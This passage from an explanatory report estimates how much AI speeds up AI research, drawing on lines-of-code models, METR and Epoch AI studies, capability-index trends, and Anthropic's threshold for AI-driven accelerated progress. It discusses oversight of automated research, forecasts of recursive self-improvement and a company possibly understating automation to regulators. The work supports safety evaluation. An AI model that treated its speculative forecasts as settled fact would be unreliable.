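The range is so narrow partly by coincidence. With β as the share of time spent coding before AI, the effect of moving σ slightly away from 1 is approximately

change in ln U = β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

A higher σ makes extra code more valuable, but it also means a smaller coding speedup can explain the code people wrote. These effects cancel when M = e², or about 7.4. Anthropic's figure of eight was close to that.

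The same figure rules out very low values of σ. At σ = 0, researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code, even if coding took no time. At σ = 0.3, coding would have to be about 114 times as fast and take 3.5% of researchers' time, a share Kwa considers implausibly low.

Kwa's version with separate low-stakes and high-stakes code gives a somewhat lower uplift of 2.3 to 2.7, depending on what share of the old coding time went into low-stakes work. If that share was half, low-stakes coding is now about 23 times as fast and high-stakes coding 2.8 times as fast, and the uplift is 2.5.

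If AI also made other work 1.3 times as fast, the Cobb-Douglas estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Some of Kwa's METR colleagues disagree with him. Claude checked his math, but a second person did not.

### Wordy code, marginal code and coding for fun

Kwa's calculation treats a new line of code as equal to an old one. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and their finished changes had 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines when METR allowed AI (95% confidence interval). If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, which Kwa calls a sketchy central estimate, an eightfold rise in lines is a 4.4-fold rise in useful code. His model of uneven code then gives an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1.

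He doubts that wordiness explains much more than a factor of two. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and newer models don't seem much wordier than their predecessors, so most of the growth from 2.5 to eight times must have another cause. But he warns that researchers who produce code too fast to read it may let it become bloated.

Some of the new code may have little value. Kwa's examples from METR include charting the dependencies between a project's tasks and completely reworking a project's statistics for a single sanity check. The CES formula already assumes that extra code is worth less, so a further discount makes sense only if people write more low-value code than the formula predicts.

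If people use their time sensibly, such code must have some minimum value, because they could have spent the same time writing important code by hand. If AI makes the marginal work at most 25 times as fast, work that would take an hour by hand still takes at least 2.4 minutes with AI. It must therefore be worth at least as much as 2.4 minutes of important coding by hand, or 4% of an hour.

Extra code can also be valuable without making models better. In April 2026, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, but nobody would have spent that long on it by hand. The fixes presumably helped customers, but more reliable software isn't algorithmic progress. METR also cautions that reports of AI's contributions favor successes, which makes it hard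 to generalize from them.

Kwa's last major caveat is that people may code more because they enjoy it. Suppose researchers who used to spend 20 of their 40 weekly working hours coding now spend 30. With a coding speedup of 5.3, they write eight times as much code but do half as much other work. At σ = 1, their uplift is the square root of 8 × 0.5, or 2. If they had written eight times as much code without cutting back on other work, the code records would be identical, but their uplift would be 2.83.

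Kwa still estimates the uplift at about 2.5. He thinks it could be below 2 only if at least one of these problems were very large and AI gave little help with work other than coding.

### The same calculation with 45 times as much code

Kwa wrote his note before the third-quarter figure came out, so the results for 45 times as much code in the table below are a new calculation with his formulas, not his own estimates. The table again assumes that coding took half of researchers' time before AI.

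| σ | Coding speedup needed for 8x | Uplift at 8x | Coding speedup needed for 45x | Time spent coding at 45x | Uplift at 45x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 2.6 | About 32,000 | Under 0.1% | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 2.75 | 550 | 4% | 3.7 |
| 0.7 | 12.5 | 2.8 | 116 | 19% | 4.9 |
| 1 | 8 | 2.8 | 45 | 50% | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 27 | 84% | 9.6 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 23 | 96% | 12.2 |

The uplift now depends heavily on σ. Near σ = 1, it is about 40 times as sensitive to σ as it was with eight times as much code, because 8 is close to e² (about 7.4) and 45 is far from it. For σ between 0.5 and 2, the highest estimate is now more than three times the lowest, whereas before the estimates varied by about 6%.

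With Greenblatt's exponents and unchanged compute, an uplift of 3.7 makes algorithmic progress about twice as fast, an uplift of 6.7 makes it 2.8 times as fast, and an uplift of 12.2 makes it 4.0 times as fast. Greenblatt's threshold for doubling overall AI progress is an uplift of 5.3, which falls between the results for σ = 0.7 and σ = 1. The same line count is therefore compatible with Anthropic being well past a doubling or well short of one.

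Every row is hard to believe. At σ = 0.5, the top of the range that economists have estimated in related settings, coding would have to be 550 times as fast and take less than two hours of a 40-hour week. Kwa thought it reasonable to assume a coding speedup below 23. With 45 times as much code, that would require σ to be slightly above 2 and researchers to spend at least 96% of their time coding, leaving them almost no time to read results or decide what to try next.

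Allowing for some code being lower-stakes than other code doesn't help much. If half the old coding time went into low-stakes code, Kwa's other model gives an uplift of 4.5, but it requires low-stakes coding to be about 300 times as fast as before.

A simpler explanation is that many of the new lines are worth much less than the old ones. Suppose eight of the 45 units of code are as useful as before and the other 37 are worth only 4% as much. All 45 are then worth about 9.5 of the old units, and the Cobb-Douglas uplift is 3.1. Researcher uplift would have grown by about 9% since the second quarter, while the number of lines grew more than fivefold.

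The filing can't show whether this happened, but the possibility makes lines of code a poor basis for estimating the multiplier from the third quarter on. Anthropic had already warned that the eightfold figure overstated the true gain. The time shares in the formula have also become harder to define. One employee hadn't written any code in about five months, and a researcher who spends the morning instructing agents could count those hours as either coding or planning.

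### Estimating hours instead of counting lines

Another approach is to estimate how long the finished work would have taken by hand, as METR did in its study of seven staff members' Claude Code sessions from January 2026. An AI judge estimated the times from summaries of the sessions and counted only the successful parts, leaving out failed attempts and time spent setting up agents.

METR measured the time staff spent by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. It counted each period once, however many agents were running. Someone who directs three agents for an hour and gets two hours' worth of work from each therefore has a time saving of 6x. The person with the largest saving averaged at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52.

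The savings of 1.5x to 13x are probably too high even for the tasks in the transcripts. METR compared the judge's estimates with 34 human estimates. They typically differed by a factor of two or three, and the judge's were usually higher. When several staff members estimated their own speedups over a few days, every estimate was below the study's figure.

Much of the work was also optional. One staff member would not have made about half of a sample of eight code changes without AI, and those changes accounted for 47% of the estimated time. If the study credited her with a 4x saving and the optional changes were worthless, the useful saving would be about 2.1x.

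The study also found that, for one staff member, the number of lines committed each day explained about 46% of the variation in the judge's time estimates. The rest had other causes, such as differences in difficulty or code that was finished on one day and committed on another.

Epoch AI applied a similar method to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. Three AI models estimated how long each of 7,524 merged code changes would have taken without AI help, and Epoch AI used the middle estimate. It then added up the estimates for each day that one of 41 core contributors worked on the code.

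| Quarter | Contributor-days | Work worth at least 12 hours | Work worth at least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

No engineer could sustain 24 hours of manual work a day, so the last column is a sign that AI did a substantial part of the work. The 2.0% for the first quarter is only two days. The share of days with that much work rose at least about eightfold compared with the second half of 2025.

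This doesn't mean that the contributors became eight times as productive. If AI raised everyone's output by 50%, a day's work previously worth more than 16 hours would be worth more than 24. The share above 24 hours could then rise many times over if it started small.

The daily totals also look small compared with Anthropic's code volume. If an engineer used to code for four hours a day, eight times as much equally demanding code would take 32 hours by hand. In the quarter when Anthropic reported its eightfold rise, fewer than one in ten contributor-days on Codex reached 24 hours. The comparison is loose because Codex contributors may have done other work outside this repository. But the AI judges tried to discount long, mechanical changes, which count as much as any other code in a tally of lines.

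Epoch AI describes its estimates as an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. For the median code change, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, a gap that could move many days across the 24-hour line. The trend is more reliable than the level, because the models' rankings of the changes by size were very similar.

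### Records of spending, time and compute

Companies could publish other records that are harder to inflate with low-value code. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for how far AI companies have automated their research and how well people oversee it. One is the capital share, the percentage of a company's R&D spending that goes to compute. It should rise as AI takes over work from people.

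Suppose that for each researcher, a company spends $1,200 a day on labor, $2,000 on compute for experiments and $600 on agents. The capital share, which is the fraction spent on compute and agents, is 68%. If spending on agents rises to $2,400 and nothing else changes, the capital share rises to 79%. It would also reach 79% if the company spent the extra $1,800 on larger experiments instead. Chip prices and wasteful use of compute can change the share too.

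Chan and colleagues therefore also want companies to report how they divide compute among training, experiments, agents for their own staff and services for customers. A growing share for internal agents would suggest more automation, especially if it grew faster than the share for customers. Total compute can stay nearly constant while its use changes sharply, as OpenAI's records show. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the compute for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but the total hardly changed because researchers moved most of the freed compute to other models.

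Records of how researchers spend their time would be the most useful addition to Kwa's calculation. Chan and colleagues suggest software that sorts activity on a researcher's screen into categories such as coding, designing experiments and reviewing AI output. If Anthropic reported 45 times as much code and researchers still spent half their time coding, the formula would give σ = 1. If they spent 19% of their time coding, it would give σ = 0.7. The records would allow σ to be measured instead of guessed, but only if the code was as valuable as before. The software would also miss thinking done away from the computer, and employees might object to being monitored.

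Companies could assess the value of AI-written code by checking random samples of changes for defects and recording whether people had reviewed them. The number of researchers is easier to report but ambiguous, because a company might need fewer people as AI takes over their work, or hire more because agents make each person more valuable.

Chan and colleagues think companies could track headcount, capital share and the division of compute relatively easily, because they already keep most of the data. Publishing these figures is harder, since a breakdown of compute could reveal a company's strategy to competitors. The researchers suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish totals for the industry. Outsiders would still need to check the data, because a company that feared regulation might understate how much it had automated.

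Even accurate records may not track the multiplier closely. Chan and colleagues point out that a company could automate nearly all its research and still have to wait for people to set the direction. Its records would then show a lot of automation but little acceleration. If AI later took over that last task, research could speed up greatly while the metrics barely changed.

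## Whether AI progress has measurably sped up

Lines of code, agent spending and survey answers measure the work that goes into AI models. If the AI R&D progress multiplier is large, the models should also be improving faster than before, and the speedup should be larger than extra spending on chips and staff can explain. Checking this requires a measure of ability that stays comparable over several years and a way to divide any speedup among its causes.

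### One scale for many models

A single benchmark covers too short a period to show whether progress has sped up, because models often go from failing most of its questions to passing nearly all of them within a year or two. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, using the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, and uses the gap between the two to predict the model's score on that benchmark.

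The units of the Epoch Capabilities Index are arbitrary, with the scale set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A rise of 14 points a year therefore means little by itself, but a change from 7 points a year to 14 means that the rate of progress on the index has doubled. Five points correspond roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon, according to the index's home page (Epoch AI, *Epoch Capabilities Index*).

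The calculations below assume that each doubling of effective compute adds the same number of points to the index. Without this assumption, a doubled slope on the index would not necessarily mean that effective compute is growing twice as fast.

### The speedup of 2024

Epoch AI found that the best score on the index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began to grow about 40% faster that October. In a later analysis, with data up to September 1, 2026, Epoch AI separated reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, from the models that came before them. The best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for the others.

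Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted later models. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. New training methods are a better explanation for this speedup than AI help, which can hardly explain it because Anthropic's code output per engineer was still flat in 2024.

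Those three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily use reinforcement learning. The fourth, WeirdML V2, gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Progress on it had not sped up, though there were few early data points. Progress on the index can therefore roughly double with almost no contribution from AI, and the doubling may not extend to work that is harder to check.

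### The speedup of 2026

Since then, the best public models' scores have risen at a nearly constant rate. Epoch AI's scores for them rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025), and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). No model that Epoch AI had scored by September 1 beat Fable 5.

The evidence of acceleration is stronger for Anthropic's own models, but it depends on the dates chosen. On Epoch AI's scale, the score of the company's best model rose about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then about 22 points a year from Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5, which is 1.7 times as fast. Extending the second period to September 1 lowers the ratio to 1.3. Part of the gain in the second period was catching up, since Sonnet 4.5 was three points behind GPT-5 and Fable 5 was ahead of every other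 public model.

METR had better data for its assessment of Anthropic, including unreleased models' scores on AECI, the company's own version of the index. It concluded that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

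The public models alone could be explained by a single large jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with equally fast progress before and after it. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule this out. A jump followed by faster progress also fits the data. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and a slope afterward 1.63 times as steep as before. If this is right, a simple before-and-after comparison overstates the lasting speedup.

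OpenAI has two measures of its own. Its November account of its research lists an "OpenAI ECI" as an output, alongside lines of code changed and experiments. It also published the log-perplexity of 13 models before reinforcement learning, which measures how badly they predict unfamiliar text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than before.

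| Measure | Start of faster trend | Change per year before | Change per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, best model | April 2024 | About 8 points | About 15 points | 1.9 |
| ECI, reasoning models compared with others | September 2024 | 6 points | 14 points | 2.3 |
| AECI, including unreleased models | October 2025 | About 15 points | About 29 points | 1.9 |
| OpenAI's log-perplexity | February 2026 | −0.022 | −0.156 | 7.1 |

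The first row uses the rounded slopes from Epoch AI's newsletter. In the third row, the slope of 29 comes from dprkay, the ratio comes from Mowshowitz, and the earlier slope is calculated from those two numbers.

The sevenfold change does not mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, reproduces figures showing that log-perplexity barely moved between GPT-4o and o3, from about 0.904 to 0.902. AECI rose from 127 to 149 between the same two models. OpenAI's gains came from reinforcement learning, which log-perplexity doesn't capture. If OpenAI then put more effort into pretraining, log-perplexity would fall much faster even if the overall rate of progress stayed the same.

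### Dividing the speedup among its causes

To estimate AI's contribution, an analyst has to subtract from the total speedup whatever would have happened without AI. This includes faster growth in training compute, additional staff and experiment compute, and new methods that people would have found anyway. The analyst attributes the remainder to AI, so any error in the total or in the subtracted parts carries over into AI's share.

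Suppose overall progress is 1.8 times as fast as before. With Greenblatt's split, the old pace was three doublings of effective compute a year, two from algorithms and one from larger training runs, so the new pace is 5.4 doublings a year. Each row below adds one more cause of the speedup to those above it. The sizes of the causes are invented, and the last column uses Greenblatt's exponents.

| What changed besides AI help | Doublings from training compute | Doublings from algorithms | Doublings from algorithms without AI | AI's share of the speedup | AI R&D progress multiplier | Researcher uplift |
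|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 4.4 | 2 | 100% | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| Training runs grew twice as fast | 2 | 3.4 | 2 | 58% | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Extra staff and experiment compute | 2 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 38% | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| A new training method | 2 | 3.4 | 3 | 17% | 1.1 | 1.3 |

All four companies would report the same 1.8, even though AI has more than doubled the pace of algorithmic progress at the first company and increased it by 13% at the last.

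Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered several explanations for the jump at Mythos Preview. Anthropic had been behind on the index and may have caught up. It may also have used an unusually large training run, since the model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it was about five times larger. A company can't keep increasing compute that much, so this would bring later progress forward without a lasting speedup. Or the model may have learned general skills for working as an agent, which would raise its scores on many benchmarks at once. Todd did not think that AI-assisted staff doing faster research explained the jump.

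Reinforcement learning can also give a temporary boost because it started small. If it takes up 1% of a model's training compute, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%, but a second tenfold increase raises it by 83%. The gains from early scaling could look like a faster trend for a year or two and then end.

Lorica reports that METR, which had the data to check, is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration at Anthropic. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. In the example, attributing 80% of the speedup to AI, with no change in training compute, gives a multiplier of about 1.8 and an uplift of 2.8, close to the second row.

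Outsiders can't check the 80% because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to interpret much of that evidence. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models. Tadepalli objected that Anthropic may have bought its faster researchers more compute for experiments. If it did, the answer would move toward the third row.

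Even complete data would not always show how much of a speedup is due to AI, because the causes multiply. Suppose AI doubles the pace of research and extra compute doubles it again, so research runs four times as fast as before. Removing either one would reduce the pace to twice the original, eliminating two-thirds of the gain, so each seems responsible for two-thirds of it. A percentage such as METR's is only meaningful with a rule for dividing this overlap.

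### The delay between research and models

While AI's help with research is growing, the trend in capabilities understates how much AI currently helps, because a model's score reflects research from months earlier. People have to test an idea at several scales, combine it with others and complete a training run before it can affect a finished model. Suppose the multiplier starts at 1 and rises steadily by 1 a year, and each model reflects research from six months before. Models finished between the sixth and the eighteenth month contain the first year's research, when the multiplier averaged 1.5, but by the eighteenth month the actual multiplier is 2.5.

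Because of this delay, AI could only have sped up development of the models that Anthropic finished in late 2025 if it was already helping researchers a lot by the spring or summer of that year. At about that time, AI was slowing down the developers in METR's first trial, and Anthropic's own staff reported a gain of 50%. These dates fit METR's view that other factors mattered more in late 2025. dprkay also expects a fairly long delay between a model's arrival and its effect on the trend. Scores for unreleased models shorten the delay only by the time between finishing a model and releasing it.

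### Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress

Anthropic has a formal reason to measure whether AI progress has sped up. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to what its models can do, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, reaching the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI automating research, rather than from more compute or other inputs.

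Comparing with the fastest earlier rate keeps the 2024 speedup from counting toward the threshold. If the earlier rate on AECI was about 15 points a year, the threshold is about 30, and dprkay's figure of 29 points falls just short. The second condition is much easier to meet than a requirement of proof, because AI only has to be a plausible cause.

By the time Anthropic released its system card for Mythos Preview in April 2026, the slope of its capabilities index had already increased. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes on the system card's method, reports that Anthropic attributed the increase to advances by human researchers and noted that the slope measures past progress. Anthropic added that even if AI had caused the increase, the work must have been done by earlier models, not Mythos Preview.

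Greenblatt replied in his Redwood Research essay that this reasoning is backward. If weaker models had sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up even more. For example, if the model before Mythos had made progress 1.4 times as fast, that would be a reason to expect a speedup of more than 1.4 times from Mythos, and to expect Mythos's successor sooner. Greenblatt considered this a minor to moderate problem with the system card.

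METR (2026) objected more broadly that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought the report's staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about risk. It also thought the overall argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

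By August, Anthropic judged that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. It was less sure of this than before because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further gains, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). It still rated the risk from automated research as low. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold.

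Estimates of the speedup kept rising that autumn. Mowshowitz cites at least 1.5 from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in late September, about 1.7 from the system card for a Haiku model, and about 1.9 after METR added recent internal models. Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had already met it. She notes that staff informally report an uplift of about 12x from internal models, close to the 10x she thinks a sustained doubling requires.

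AP (2026) described the finding as showing that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. But much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the speedup may be smaller for the messier abilities that research also requires.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different kind of threshold, in which companies would agree on limits based on log-perplexity and other measurements. No company would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan supports shared measures but sees problems with relying on log-perplexity. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same log-perplexity but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI, according to the figures in oaoage. Companies could also change their log-perplexity by adjusting their training or the format of the test, and a limit might push them toward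 more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Anthropic prefers a combination of measures, including one of how much AI speeds up AI research.

### Why the same trend supports opposite forecasts

People who accept a doubling can still disagree about what comes next. CSET's workshop report describes four ways that automation could affect research. In the first, each gain in AI's abilities lets it do more of the research, and an initial boost of perhaps 20% grows to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond. In the second, automation spreads just as widely, but further improvements become so hard to find that progress levels off. In the third, the tasks AI can't do limit the overall speedup, as Amdahl's law predicts. In the fourth, people keep finding new kinds of work that only they can do, so progress is very fast but still depends on them.

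A doubling in 2026 is compatible with all of these. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, it would lead to superintelligence within about a year, though she calls this calculation naive. Naam thinks benchmark trends exaggerate progress, because agents complete much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. The CSET workshop had already noted that if nobody has seen a bottleneck, either there isn't one or it hasn't started to matter yet.

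Workshop participants on both sides could explain away contrary evidence. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, those who expected slow progress saw a lack of general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress blamed the software connecting the model to the computer. When AI took over more tasks, those who expected fast progress thought this would speed up work on the remaining tasks, while those who expected slow progress thought the easy tasks had just been automated first. CSET suggests tracking more informative signs, such as the fraction of improvements for which an AI would deserve to be first author, or how far a company's internal models are ahead of its public ones.

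In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tested what evidence would change people's minds. They asked eight AI forecasting specialists and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records on general questions, about a threefold acceleration. This meant that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If it doubled three times a year over those six years, it would have to double 18 times in two years to meet this threshold. Growth at twice the old pace would fall short, with 12 doublings.

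The specialists gave this a median chance of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. Both groups thought better post-training methods were the most likely source of an acceleration and considered much faster growth in physical compute unlikely. The definition counts progress from any source, so an acceleration could qualify even if AI caused none of it.

Learning that AI had beaten people at the day-long problems in *RE-Bench* would not have changed the forecasts much, because many participants already expected this by 2027. But if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the two groups' medians would be 20.5% and 18%, which would remove most of their disagreement. The groups differed more about what would happen if an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the specialists thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while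 some superforecasters remained much more skeptical.
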